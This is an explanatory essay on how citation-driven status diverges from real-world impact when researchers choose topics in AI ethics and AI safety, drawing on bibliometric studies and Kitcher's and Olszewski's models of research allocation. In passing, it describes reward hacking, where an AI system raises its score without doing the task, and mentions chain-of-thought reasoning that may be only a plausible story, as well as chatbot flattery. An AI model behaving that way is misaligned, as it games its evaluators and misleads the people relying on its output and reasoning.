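# Status and impact in the choice of research topics in AI ethics and AI safety

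## What separates status from impact in research?

Status in research is a person's standing with others, which researchers gain through citations, prizes, posts, grants, media attention and the approval of their peers. Impact is the difference a piece of research makes to people's lives, or to the safety of AI systems, compared with what would have happened without it. The two often rise together, as when a new vaccine makes its inventors famous. But the topic that would bring a researcher the most status may not be the one that would have the most impact, and the researcher then has to weigh one against the other. This choice is uncomfortable in AI ethics and AI safety because people in both fields justify their work by the harm it prevents, while their careers depend on much the same rewards as careers elsewhere in science.

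### What the two fields study

AI ethics is research on the moral and social effects of AI, such as discrimination, privacy, labour and accountability. AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, misuse or the pursuit of goals that nobody intended. The boundary between them is partly a matter of convention. Under the working definitions in *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on social bias in language models belongs to ethics unless its authors treat the bias mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced systems. Similar experiments can therefore fall under either field, depending on how their authors frame them.

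Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety and found that some concerns appeared almost entirely in one field. Facial recognition and the lack of recourse against automated decisions were among those peculiar to ethics. An ethics researcher might ask whether a police force's face-matching software misidentifies black women more often than white men, or whether someone refused a loan by a bank's software can find out what would have changed the result. A typical safety question is whether a language model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it prints before its answer, reflects the computation that produced the answer or is just a plausible story. Engineers also train many systems to maximise a score, and safety researchers worry that a system will find a way to raise the score without doing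 the task. This problem, called reward hacking, is one of five in an early technical agenda that Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe as formative for the safety field.

AI ethics and AI safety share some problems, such as opaque models and unreliable benchmarks (standard tests on which researchers compare systems), but their researchers mostly collaborate within their own field. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship at twelve conferences and found that 83% of the ties joined authors in the same field. Status depends on the regard of other people, and these figures suggest that for most researchers those people are in their own field.

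### How researchers earn credit

Credit is the recognition a researcher receives for a result. Researchers can use it to get jobs, money and influence, so even those who don't care about fame need some.

The easiest form of recognition to count is the citation, a mention of one paper in the reference list of another. Hirsch (2005), in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*, proposed summarising a researcher's citations in one number, the h-index. A researcher has an h-index of 10 if ten of their papers have at least ten citations each and none of the others has more than ten. Someone with five papers, cited 30, 12, 4, 3 and 1 times, has an h-index of 3. It would still be 3 if the top paper had 3,000 citations, so the h-index favours steady output over a single large success. Based on physicists' records, Hirsch suggested, with large error bars, that an h-index of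 about 12 might be typical for tenure at a major research university and about 18 for a full professorship. He also warned that scientists working outside the mainstream will not reach the very high values of the leading people in highly topical areas.

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, and acceptance at a leading one is itself a credential. NeurIPS, among the largest in machine learning, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid main-track submissions in 2025, or 24.5%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Organisers use such selectivity to promote their conferences. In the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026), a programme co-chair of CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, mentioned its low acceptance rate and called it "one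 of the most selective and prestigious technical events in the field".

A credential's value depends on how other people treat it. The China Association for Science and Technology used to recognise NeurIPS papers directly as representative work in applications to its programmes. It stopped doing so for papers accepted in 2026, after a dispute over submission guidelines that excluded institutions on a US trade blacklist, according to *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網. Researchers must now apply to have those papers recognised. A NeurIPS paper of the same quality therefore became less useful to its author, for reasons unrelated to its contents.

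Papers and citations help researchers win grants and posts. Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, collected 532 policies on promotion to full professor, covering 121 countries. By their weighted estimates, 92% of the policies use some quantitative measure of research output, 79% mention funding, 69% awards, 62% the number of publications, 53% societal impact and only 27% citations. Funding is an input to research, but these policies count winning it as an achievement, so a researcher whose papers help win a grant can then use the grant to support a case for promotion. A mention of societal impact in a policy doesn't show how heavily a promotion committee weighs it. The policies also cover only universities, whereas many safety researchers work in companies and non-profits.

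Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that safety researchers often release new findings as preprints (papers posted before peer review) and blog posts. Forum votes or a journalist's interest can therefore build a researcher's reputation before any referee has seen the work.

### Why evaluators rely on proxies

Each of these rewards depends on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure, as a citation count may stand in for usefulness. Evaluators know this but use proxies anyway, mainly because reading is slow. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) estimates that reviewing the 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS in 2026 requires about 184,000 hours of expert time, at about three reviews per paper and two hours per review. A department with two hundred applicants for one post cannot review all their papers again, so it relies on the conference's acceptance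 decisions.

According to *Heuristics as conceptual lens for understanding and studying the usage of bibliometrics* (2018), evaluators are most tempted to rely on metrics when they are short of time, must judge work outside their own specialism, and have many people or institutions to assess. All three conditions are common in hiring. Metrics are also very easy to find. Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar all supply an author's h-index, according to a Becker Medical Library guide. Lim and colleagues add that metrics look objective and that people hope they will curb favouritism. Lim and colleagues themselves doubt that metrics are objective, since citations partly reflect who knows whom.

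Anyone who judges research by whether it was accepted inherits the errors of peer review. In 2014 and again in 2021, the NeurIPS organisers had two independent committees review a sample of the same papers. Each time, the second committee rejected about half of what the first had accepted, as Arbuzov and colleagues recount. Yet for 2027 ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, will limit submissions from authors who have never published at a major venue, so one acceptance now helps an author get a chance at the next.

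Evaluators use proxies partly to save time and money, but more fundamentally because they cannot look impact up. Impact tends to come years after the hiring decision, and measuring it requires knowing what would have happened without the research.

### Impact as a comparison

The word "impact" can cause confusion because it is also used for citations. Hirsch offered the h-index as an estimate of "the importance, significance, and broad impact" of a scientist's work, and specialists in research metrics still speak of citation impact. Defining impact as citations leaves out whether the cited work does any good. The impact that matters to a patient or a benefit claimant is the difference between what happens with the study and what would have happened without it.

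Suppose a team discovers a flaw in software that hospitals use to decide which patients to see first. The hospitals correct it at once, which spares 100 patients a month a harmful delay, or 6,000 patients over five years. But a rival group would have published the same finding six months later, and the hospitals would have acted on that paper just as quickly. The team's impact is therefore the 600 patients spared in the first six months, since the other 5,400 would have been spared anyway.

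If a team makes a discovery six months before another team would have, the world benefits only six months sooner, but the team's credit does not shrink in the same proportion. Under the priority rule, the custom that the first to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit for it, a lead of six months can bring almost as much credit as a lead of twenty years. A researcher who finds something that nobody else was looking for may have few colleagues to cite the paper, even if the discovery came five years earlier than it otherwise would have.

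The subtraction is rarely as simple as in the hospital case. The rival's paper might have been clearer, or the hospitals might have ignored it. The team's early publication may free the rival to do something else valuable, or the rival may still spend the spring finishing a paper that no longer adds anything. A full account of the team's decision would also subtract the value of whatever else it could have done with the time. Sometimes six months matters a lot. If a company is about to release a system with a dangerous fault, a warning this month may prevent harm that the same warning half a year later could not. Estimates of impact therefore depend on guesses about other people's plans, and two careful, well-informed researchers can disagree by a factor of ten.

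### Motive, reward and effect

Arguments about status in research often confuse a researcher's motive, the reward the research system gives and the effect of the work, which vary independently. A researcher who wants above all to appear on television might look for dangerous faults in the most popular chatbot, find one that nobody else was close to finding, and do a great deal of good because the company repairs it within a week. An altruist might spend fifteen years on safeguards for a type of system that engineers then stop building, and so have little effect.

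In *Next Wave Artificial Intelligence*, Jenkins, Lopresti and Mitchell (2020) wrote that in AI research the ethical consequences often "cannot compete with profits or citations". They asked for changes in the mindset of developers and in how the system rewards publications and products. The second change may matter more, because status and impact can diverge even when nobody is seeking status. If everyone in a field wanted only to help but every university hired by h-index, the people who happened to pick heavily cited topics would get the posts and train the next generation, while the others would drift away. After twenty years, the field's topics would have shifted.

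Researchers' motives are mixed. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about studies with human participants. One doctoral student, whose adviser cared mainly about benchmark scores, planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while keeping the thesis looking like ordinary AI research. This student wants impact and is using the credit from conventional work to gain the freedom to pursue it. Another avoided human studies because she wanted colleagues to accept her as a theorist and feared that they would otherwise dismiss her as a woman doing "woman" research. She was concerned about status, but it would be unfair to call this vanity because she was protecting herself against prejudice.

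Choosing a good topic is also different from executing the research well. A careful experiment can answer a question that makes no difference to anyone, and a sloppy experiment on an urgent question can mislead the people who act on it. Bo and colleagues heard several complaints about execution. A policy manager at a non-profit called existing trials of how people interact with AI badly designed and poorly controlled. An industry researcher made a similar complaint about benchmarks that treat an arbitrary scale from 0 to 100 as the measure of goodness. Neither complaint is about whether the topics were worth studying. A referee can check much of the execution from the paper itself, but the value of the topic depends on what happens outside the paper.

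### A doctoral student's choice

A hypothetical example illustrates these distinctions. A doctoral student has time for one more large project and could do either of two equally well. The first is a new benchmark for a much-discussed failure of chatbots, agreeing with users who are wrong. The second is a follow-up study of people flagged for investigation by fraud-detection software that a government already uses. The student would trace some of those people, find out who lost benefit payments and for how long, and learn whether the appeals process worked.

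The first project is cheaper and quicker. One of the researchers whom Bo and colleagues interviewed said that computational work costs under $1,000 per paper and that a benchmark takes a few months. Another had planned a study of people using AI, at an estimated cost of $300,000, but dropped it after losing the grant. That study involved neuroscience methods, so interviews with claimants should cost far less. A third said that field studies depend on partnerships and may take ten times as long for a smaller result. Some interviewees had advisers who opposed human studies outright, and one said such work lacked prestige in their community.

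The survey gives only weak support for the idea that ambition draws students to benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time at 2.6 and lack of funding at 2.3 as barriers to human research, but effects on their careers at 0.93 and on publication at 1.0. People may understate career worries, and advisers and funders decide who gets the time and money, so ambition and lack of resources overlap as explanations. Still, a student who passes over the fraud study may be unable to pay for it.

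Nothing so far shows which project would do more good. Chatbot developers might adopt the benchmark and reduce a fault that affects millions of conversations a day. They might also ignore it because four other groups have released similar tests that year, and then it would have almost no impact, however often it was cited. The fraud study might give a court or a minister the evidence to restore payments to thousands of households. But it might change little if the agency has already decided to scrap the software, or if a national audit office is halfway through the same inquiry with better access to the files. The student can find out some of this before committing, by asking the developers what they would use and the agency what it plans, and there are more systematic tests for such a choice. When the adviser asks for a decision, though, each project's likely citations will be much easier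 to estimate than its impact.

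## Do highly cited topics turn out to be the useful ones?

Whether highly cited research is also useful depends a lot on which papers one compares, and most of the evidence comes from science at large. If the two usually went together, the student could pick the project likely to attract more citations and expect it to be more useful as well.

### Citations and public use

The best evidence that citations track usefulness comes from Yin, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Science as a Public Good*. They searched US government documents, news reports and US patents for references to academic papers. Of the papers published from 2005 to 2014, government documents referred to 116,462, the news covered 216,657 and patents cited 764,553. The researchers counted how many of these were "hits", meaning papers in the top 1% by citations for their field and year.

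If public use were unrelated to citations, about 1% of the used papers would be hits. In this preprint, the shares were 16.3% for government documents, 18.5% for news and 10.5% for patents. The figures in the version published in 2022 differ somewhat. About half of the papers that appeared in two of the three places were hits, and for papers that appeared in all three, the rate was 82.8 times the baseline. In every broad field of research, from physics to philosophy, used papers were far more likely than average to be hits.

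These figures give the share of used papers that are hits, but a researcher choosing a topic wants to know the chance that a hit will be used. Suppose a field has 10,000 papers, including 100 hits, and government documents refer to 50 of the 10,000. At the rate above, about 8 of those 50 would be hits. A hit would then be about 19 times as likely as an ordinary paper to reach a government document, but about 92 of the 100 hits would never reach one, and about 42 of the 50 papers that did would be ordinary.

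References are also an imperfect measure of use. Yin and colleagues describe them as proxies and note that science reaches the public by other routes, such as television, testimony to Congress and private consulting. If an AI company adopts a published safety test for internal checks, that may not appear in any of the three sources. A reference in a report also doesn't show that anyone acted on the paper, or that things would have gone worse without it. The agreement is between two kinds of mention, and fame could produce some of it. Journalists cover papers that scientists already talk about, and news coverage may bring in more citations.

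In the same data, patents draw on computer science much more than government documents or the news do, while the reverse is true of the social sciences. Judging usefulness by patents alone would therefore make the student's study of benefit claimants look nearly worthless. Across 294 subfields, the three kinds of use together accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in US funding per paper. Well-funded subfields tend to be ones that the public uses, although the funding may have led to some of that use.

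### Graded impact in British universities

The UK collects more direct evidence of impact. Its Research Excellence Framework (REF), a periodic assessment of university research, requires departments to submit case studies on how their work changed something outside academia. Panels of academics and research users grade each one from unclassified to four stars. Impact made up 20% of the overall assessment in 2014 and 25% in 2021, according to *An analysis of the contributions of the Collaborations for Leadership*. The panels judge the reach and significance of the benefit but don't have to estimate what would have happened without the research, so even a top grade isn't quite a measure of impact.

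Ravenscroft, Liakata and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring scientific impact beyond academia*, tested whether citations could predict the 2014 grades. They downloaded 6,637 case studies, extracted the references and matched them to papers in three large open collections, which linked 1,052 papers to 647 case studies. The REF doesn't publish grades for individual case studies, so they used averages for 235 departments. They then calculated correlations, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means none.

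Correlations with departments' impact grades, from Ravenscroft and colleagues:

| Measure | All fields | Computer science |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, adjusted for field and year | 0.035 | −0.003 |
| Average h-index of the authors | −0.005 | 0.168 |
| h-index of the case study's own papers | 0.141 | 0.418 |
| Online attention (Altmetric score) | −0.080 | 0.058 (four departments) |

Most of these are close to zero. A model that combined several measures predicted the grades worse than guessing the average every time.

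The figure of 0.418 for computer science looks like an exception, but it is weak support for judging AI research by citations. It is one of 20 correlations for separate fields, which range from −0.43 to 0.46, and with so many small samples a few are bound to look high by chance. An h-index also can't exceed the number of papers behind it, and the matching found fewer than two papers per case study on average, so a higher score may mostly mean that the matching found more of the department's papers.

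The near-zero results are also somewhat suspect because the grades hardly vary, which would make any real relationship look weaker. In 2014, 84% of case studies received one of the top two grades. *Research impact*, a narrative review, reports that many panel members found the scoring too crude to distinguish between case studies. Averaging by department would weaken the relationship further, since a department's grade also covers case studies that the matching missed. So the study is good evidence that citations can't replace REF grades, but weaker evidence that citations and benefits are unrelated.

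Both sets of findings can be true. Yin and colleagues compared papers across a literature full of work that hardly anyone reads. A high citation count at least shows that somebody found a paper worth mentioning, and a paper that nobody reads is unlikely to help anyone. Ravenscroft and colleagues started with research that universities had picked as their best examples of impact. That selection had already removed most of the useless papers, and citations were little help in ranking the rest.

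A student choosing between two respectable projects is closer to the British case. Citations might help the student avoid a subject that nobody cares about, but they are little help in judging whether a benchmark for flattery in chatbots would do more good than a study of people who lost their benefits.

### The odds on a new topic

Citations also influence which projects researchers start. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) studied this in biomedical chemistry in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, a preprint of an article that appeared in 2015. They used 6,455,756 abstracts from MEDLINE, a database of medical research, to build a network of chemicals, in which two chemicals are linked once they have appeared in the same article.

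They used the network to sort research into five strategies. A "jump" introduces a chemical that is new to the literature. A "new consolidation" makes the first link between two known chemicals in the same cluster, which is roughly a subfield, while a "new bridge" makes the first link between known chemicals in different clusters. "Repeat consolidations" and "repeat bridges" revisit published links.

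Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links that scientists studied were repeats, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and only 1.8% were jumps. These proportions barely changed over the period, although the ratio of untried to known links rose from 22:1 to 188:1. Foster and colleagues allow that most untried links may well be worthless, but they still think scientists were passing up good opportunities.

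In the three years after publication, papers that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, compared with 11.00 for papers with at least one new link and 12.90 for papers with a new chemical. These averages may overstate the incentive to do more adventurous research, because they cover only projects that ended in a publication.

A project's expected citations are the average reward for that kind of paper multiplied by the chance of getting it published. To match a repeat on expected citations, a new link needs at least 76% (8.38/11.00) of the repeat's chance of publication, and a jump needs at least 65% (8.38/12.90). If nine in ten repeat projects lead to a paper, a new link must succeed about 69% of the time and a jump about 58%. Foster and colleagues thought it unlikely that risky projects succeed that often, and concluded that repeating is usually the better way to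 collect citations.

That conclusion depends on a judgement about failure rates, because failed projects leave no abstracts to count. The calculation also counts failure as worth nothing, but a scientist can often get a modest paper out of an ambitious project that went wrong, so the gamble is less bad than it looks. On the other hand, a doctoral student has time for only one or two big projects and can't rely on the average over many attempts. The student's fraud study could fail because the agency refuses access to its records, while the benchmark will almost certainly produce a paper.

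Foster and colleagues think the hope of extraordinary recognition is the most plausible reason scientists take risks that citations don't make up for. They looked at the winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry, using papers written in the 30 years before each award, and found that the winners' papers contained more jumps and new consolidations than the literature as a whole. If so, scientists who want status have a reason to choose new topics, which might win them a Nobel Prize, as well as familiar ones, which help them keep a steady record. But a list of winners leaves out scientists who took risks and failed, and Foster and colleagues leave open whether high achievers take more risks, see further ahead or are just luckier.

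New chemistry is not always useful, and this study measures importance by citations and prizes. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) describes a companion study that comes closer to measuring the benefits. The researchers used a supercomputer to test thousands of strategies for choosing experiments. They found that the efficient strategies become more adventurous as a field matures, while real scientists become more conservative and concentrate on well-studied molecules. To counter this, Evans suggested rewarding whole groups, as Bell Labs once did, or funding individual scientists independently of any one project, so that they could spread the risk over several.

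### More citations, fewer topics

A method can also bring its users more citations while drawing them towards the same subjects. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. A language model trained to recognise papers that used AI methods, from early machine learning to today's chatbots, identified 310,957, or 0.75% of the total. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it also became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

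To measure the range of topics, the researchers used another model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest member. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers than for others. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues suggest that many researchers gather around a few popular results without engaging much with each other's work.

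The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers and doesn't mean that science as a whole shrank by that amount after AI arrived. The distance depends on the single most unusual paper in each batch, although a separate measure of how evenly papers spread across topics showed a difference in the same direction.

The study also doesn't establish that using AI caused the career gains. Ambitious scientists in rich laboratories may have been quicker to adopt it. The advantage remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, which helps, but that comparison can't account for drive, good advisers or access to data. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully identify the causal link. A more convincing test would use a close to random way of deciding who got the tools, such as a computing centre that allocated time by lottery.

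Hao and colleagues found that AI use had almost no relationship with a topic's earlier impact or its priority for funders. The availability of data seemed to matter much more, and is the likely reason for the narrowing. If so, scientists were choosing topics where the new tools worked, which may or may not be where the need was greatest. Sometimes the two coincide, since a common disease produces many records and harms many people. Hao and colleagues also grant that overlapping work can help with replication and produce solid practical solutions.

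Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) report more encouraging results in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*. They compared 697,551 papers that used or developed AI with 430,165 that did not, this time including computer science. After adjusting for field, year and other differences, they found AI papers 16.1 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth for unusual combinations of sources and 9.6 points more likely to be in the top tenth for citations over ten years. This evidence is also correlational, and it needn't contradict the narrowing, because each paper may combine sources in an unusual way while the papers as a group concentrate on the same areas.

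The measure of novelty probably overstates how novel AI papers are, though. Papers score higher if they cite outlets that are rarely cited together, and a geologist who applies a standard neural network will cite machine-learning conferences alongside geology journals. Papers that only applied existing AI tools scored highest on this measure, but had the smallest advantage in introducing new terms that others later used.

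Ding and colleagues define creative work as both novel and useful, but they measure usefulness by citations. This assumes that highly cited work is useful, which is the question here, so a finding that AI papers are more "creative" can't show whether patients or the public gained more from them.

### What machine-learning papers give as their purpose

For machine learning itself, the best-known evidence concerns the reasons researchers give for their work. *Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021) reports an analysis of 100 of the most highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Birhane and her colleagues coded each paper for the values it promoted and for any connection it drew to a need in society. They found no mention of such a need in 71% of the papers, and a rigorous case for how the work would meet one in only 3%.

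The analysis identified 67 values. The most common was performance, followed by building on past work, generalisation (how well a system works on new data) and efficiency. These are mostly things another machine-learning researcher would want to know about.

The newest papers in the sample are from 2019, before chatbots reached the general public. A current sample might look different, if only because it is much easier to mention a social need when hundreds of millions of people use the technology. The sample also contained only highly cited papers, so it can't show that citations favour work with no social purpose. Little-cited papers may have mentioned social needs just as rarely.

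A paper's failure to mention society is poor evidence that the paper is useless. If hospitals use a faster way to train neural networks to build a better system for spotting tumours, the paper that introduced the method has done a lot of good, even if it never mentions people. Inventors do draw on this kind of research, judging by the heavy use of computer science in patents. Claims of social benefit are also weak evidence of usefulness, because a sentence about curing cancer is easy to add to an introduction and may have no bearing on what the method can do. To learn whether the famous papers were the useful ones, someone would have to trace both famous and obscure papers on the same problems to the products and decisions that relied on them, and then ask how soon another team would have had the same idea.

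## Can the pursuit of credit still spread researchers well across topics?

Even if citations are a poor guide to which of two papers is more useful, competition for credit could still put about the right number of people on each problem. A researcher who wants recognition has a reason to avoid a problem that hundreds of others are working on, because someone else will probably solve it first. But the researcher also has a reason to join them, because they are the people most likely to cite the result. Philosophers and economists have built mathematical models of both incentives, in which the first spreads researchers across problems and the second concentrates them on popular ones.

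### Competing for a shared prize

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, started from a problem with disinterested scientists. If they all judge the evidence in the same way and work on the most promising idea, they will all work on the same idea, even when it is only slightly more promising than its rival. The community would do better if some of them worked on the rival. In the 1920s and 1930s, for example, geophysical calculations seemed to rule out continental drift, but a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher suggests that this was better for geology than if everyone had given up on it.

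He then imagined chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule and can use either of two methods. If n people use method i, the chance that it delivers the structure is

pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn))

Here pᵢ is the chance that the method would work with unlimited labour, and k measures how quickly the chance of success rises with effort. Each extra person raises the chance by less than the one before. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumed that the two methods can't both succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances.

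With N people in all, the best split is the one at which an extra person would add as much to either method, so that p₁e^(−kn) = p₂e^(−k(N−n)). Taking logarithms gives the number who should use method 1:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k

If this comes to N or more, everyone should use method 1.

Kitcher gives no worked figures, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate his formulas. Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.02, and the two methods would have 0.6 and 0.3 chances of success with unlimited labour. If all 100 chemists use the better method, they have a 0.519 chance of finding the structure. The best split assigns 67 to the better method and 33 to the other, which raises the chance to 0.588. With fewer than 35 chemists, though, it would be best for everyone to use the better method, so a small community has less reason to diversify.

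Now suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize, and that if a method succeeds, everyone using it is equally likely to win. A chemist's chance of winning is then the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. If all 100 use method 1, each has a 0.52% chance. The first to switch to method 2 would have a 0.59% chance, so someone switches. Others follow until 91 people use method 1 and 9 use method 2, when nobody can improve their chances by switching.

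| How the chemists choose | Method 1 | Method 2 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the better method | 100 | 0 | 0.519 |
| Everyone competes for a shared prize | 91 | 9 | 0.552 |
| A planner finds the best split | 67 | 33 | 0.588 |

Selfish chemists therefore do better than disinterested ones, but they achieve just under half of the possible improvement. They stop short because each chemist's chance of the prize is an equal share of their method's chance of success, while the community's benefit depends on how much one more chemist adds to that chance. With 91 chemists on method 1 and 9 on method 2, moving one more to method 2 would lower method 1's chance of success by 0.0020 and raise method 2's by 0.0050. The community would gain, but that chemist's chance of the prize would fall from 0.553% to 0.544%.

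Competition works much better when a few people can exploit most of what a method offers. If k is 0.2 instead of 0.02, the chemists settle at 67 to 33 and have a 0.8996 chance of success, compared with 0.9000 for the best split. More generally, Kitcher proved that when k is large, the split settles near p₁N/(p₁ + p₂), and if the methods are almost equally promising, the result is close to ideal.

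The conclusion changes if the first few people on a method achieve very little. Kitcher modelled this with an S-shaped curve, where success becomes likely only once enough people join. Suppose each of the same two methods needs 20 people to reach its full chance of success. With all 100 chemists on method 1, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize, but one who left for method 2 would have only about 0.2%. So nobody leaves, and the community has a 60% chance of success when it could have 90%.

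If three people moved together, each would have slightly more than 0.6%, and others would then gain by following until the split reached 67 to 33. Kitcher therefore proposed letting laboratory directors move their staff and students as a group. A doctoral student faces the same problem when starting on a topic that needs shared data, specialist referees and a few colleagues. Such a topic may be worth pursuing for a group of five but not for the student alone.

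### Why reward only the first?

Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), argued that the priority rule is especially good at dividing researchers efficiently in races where the first discovery greatly benefits society and the second adds nothing. As Romero explains the argument in *Novelty vs. Replicability* (2017), the rule still spreads researchers over several programmes, but it draws more of them to the promising ones than a scheme that rewarded each programme for its expected usefulness.

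In a hypothetical case, two teams are working on vaccines for the same disease, with independent chances of success of 60% and 30%. Both will succeed 18% of the time. If society rewarded every success, the stronger team could expect twice as much as the weaker one. Under the priority rule, only the first team to succeed is rewarded. If the stronger team is first in two-thirds of the cases where both succeed, its chance of being rewarded is 54% and the weaker team's is 18%, a ratio of three to one. The rule therefore discourages people from joining a programme whose success would often come too late to matter.

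Strevens defends the priority rule on the grounds that the prospect of credit guides researchers' choice of what to work on. The rule can give a researcher who narrowly finishes first far more credit than the lead was worth, but this doesn't refute his defence, because excessive credit can still lead researchers to choose the right projects.

A more serious difficulty is that most research isn't a race with an obvious winner. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, point out that scientists don't read every publication and often credit a discovery to the first person they hear made it. For example, the economist Thomas Schelling is famous for a model of how neighbourhoods become segregated, although James Sakoda had published a more general version earlier. Schelling's later book brought the idea to a much wider audience.

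Rubin and Schneider simulated networks of 100 scientists in which two people make the same discovery and news of it spreads through their contacts. A discoverer gets the prestige if at least two-thirds of the community credits them. Well-connected scientists got it more often, and they tended to be those who had joined earliest. In one version, a second social group entered the profession later than the first. When a member of each group made the same discovery, the member of the earlier group got the prestige 42.3% of the time and the member of the later group 16.7%, and the rest were ties. The model included no prejudice and no difference in ability between the groups.

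They then let the scientists choose between two research programmes, for which the best split was 70 to 30. The scientists started at that split but quickly moved away from it, because they chose the programme where others like them had recently received credit. How far they moved depends on the simulation's assumptions, including that scientists judge their chances from only the latest round of discoveries. Still, the priority rule can divide scientists efficiently only if they expect to receive the credit when they make a discovery first.

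### Writing for an audience

Olszewski (2018), in *A theory of citations*, modelled researchers who seek citations. Each writes one paper, on topic X or topic Y, and knows how valuable to society their paper on each topic would be. "Partisan" researchers choose the topic where their paper would be more valuable, while "strategic" researchers choose the one where they expect more citations. A paper's expected citations equal its value multiplied by the share of later researchers who work on the same topic, so even a good paper gets none if no later researchers work on its topic.

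In this model, the outcome is best when everyone behaves like a partisan. But if more people are better at X than at Y, strategic researchers have a reason to write on X even when they are better at Y. Each one who does this enlarges the future audience for X, which attracts others. Suppose 60% of later researchers will work on X and the rest on Y. A researcher whose paper on Y would be 20% more valuable than their paper on X can still expect more citations for the paper on X, because its audience is 50% larger.

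In Olszewski's second example, two-thirds of researchers are better at topic X and one-third are better at topic Y. Their abilities follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones are rare. When half of the researchers are strategic, X attracts 75% of the papers, although two-thirds would be best.

The same example can be solved for any share of strategic researchers. Call that share p and the share of papers on Y, the smaller topic, y. Partisans make up 1 − p of the population and a third of them write on Y, which contributes (1 − p)/3. Strategic researchers write on Y only if its value to them, multiplied by y, exceeds the value of X multiplied by 1 − y. With this distribution of abilities, a fraction 2y/3 of them meet the condition. Therefore

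y = (1 − p)/3 + 2py/3, which gives y = (1 − p)/(3 − 2p)

for any p below 1. The table applies this formula and adds two other quantities that follow from the same assumptions: how much better a strategic researcher's paper on Y must be before they choose it, and how much of the total value the community loses.

| Share who are strategic | Papers on the smaller topic | Advantage needed to choose it | Value lost |
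|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 2 times (for a lone strategic researcher) | 0% |
| 0.5 | 25.0% | 3 times | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 14.3% | 6 times | 9.1% |

As p approaches 1, the smaller topic disappears. Until then, the loss of value is small relative to the number of people who move. When half are strategic, a quarter of those who should be working on Y have left, but the community loses only about 3% of the value, because the people who leave are mostly those whose advantage at Y was small. In real research the loss could be much larger, since this calculation assumes that a paper's value doesn't depend on how many others there are on the same topic. If the tenth paper on a popular topic is worth less than the first, each person who switches to that topic wastes more value than calculated here.

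Olszewski also found that citation-seeking distorts the choices of more people when talent is general than when it is specific to a topic. This may matter in AI, where someone who can build a benchmark for flattery in chatbots can probably build one for another fault that is attracting more attention. An expert on interviewing benefit claimants would find it harder to switch topics and has less reason to chase the latest one.

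### The rush before a breakthrough

Researchers may also crowd into a topic before there is much useful work to do on it. Olszewski's example is a technology that will generate large data sets, which researchers expect will help answer important questions once someone works out how to use them. People who write on the topic early can expect citations from those who join once the data are available. These early writers can also cite anyone who wrote even earlier, so researchers have an incentive to start writing as soon as they hear about the technology.

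The number of papers on a topic can therefore be higher before the breakthrough than when it happens. Suppose two topics, A and B, normally attract half of the researchers each. A breakthrough next year will make A the better topic for 60% of them, for that year only. Someone writing this year will be cited from next year on, and counts each year's citations half as much as those of the year before. A will then have 55% of the weighted future audience and B 45%, so a paper on B would have to be about 22% better to earn as many citations.

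If few researchers have such a large advantage at either topic, nearly all the strategic ones choose A. When 80% are strategic and the partisans split evenly, about 90% of this year's papers are on A. Next year that share falls to 60%. By then researchers expect the two topics to be equally popular from then on, so even the strategic ones write on whichever suits them better.

These numbers are invented, and the effect depends on many people being almost equally good at both topics. With the exponential abilities from the earlier example, there would be a smaller rise before the breakthrough and no peak. The model also assumes that everyone knows when the breakthrough will come. If it never comes, the early papers have an audience only while people keep expecting it.

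### When credit disperses researchers and when it herds them

The two models disagree because a newcomer lowers the reward each researcher can expect in one and raises it in the other. In Kitcher's first case, a newcomer takes a share of a prize but adds little to the chance of winning it, so everyone else using the method can expect less. Researchers move to less crowded methods until the rewards are equal. In Olszewski's model, a newcomer brings more citations to researchers already working on a topic, so a popular topic becomes more attractive as it fills up, and the pursuit of credit concentrates researchers there. Kitcher's S-shaped case has both effects, because the first people to join a method help one another and later ones compete.

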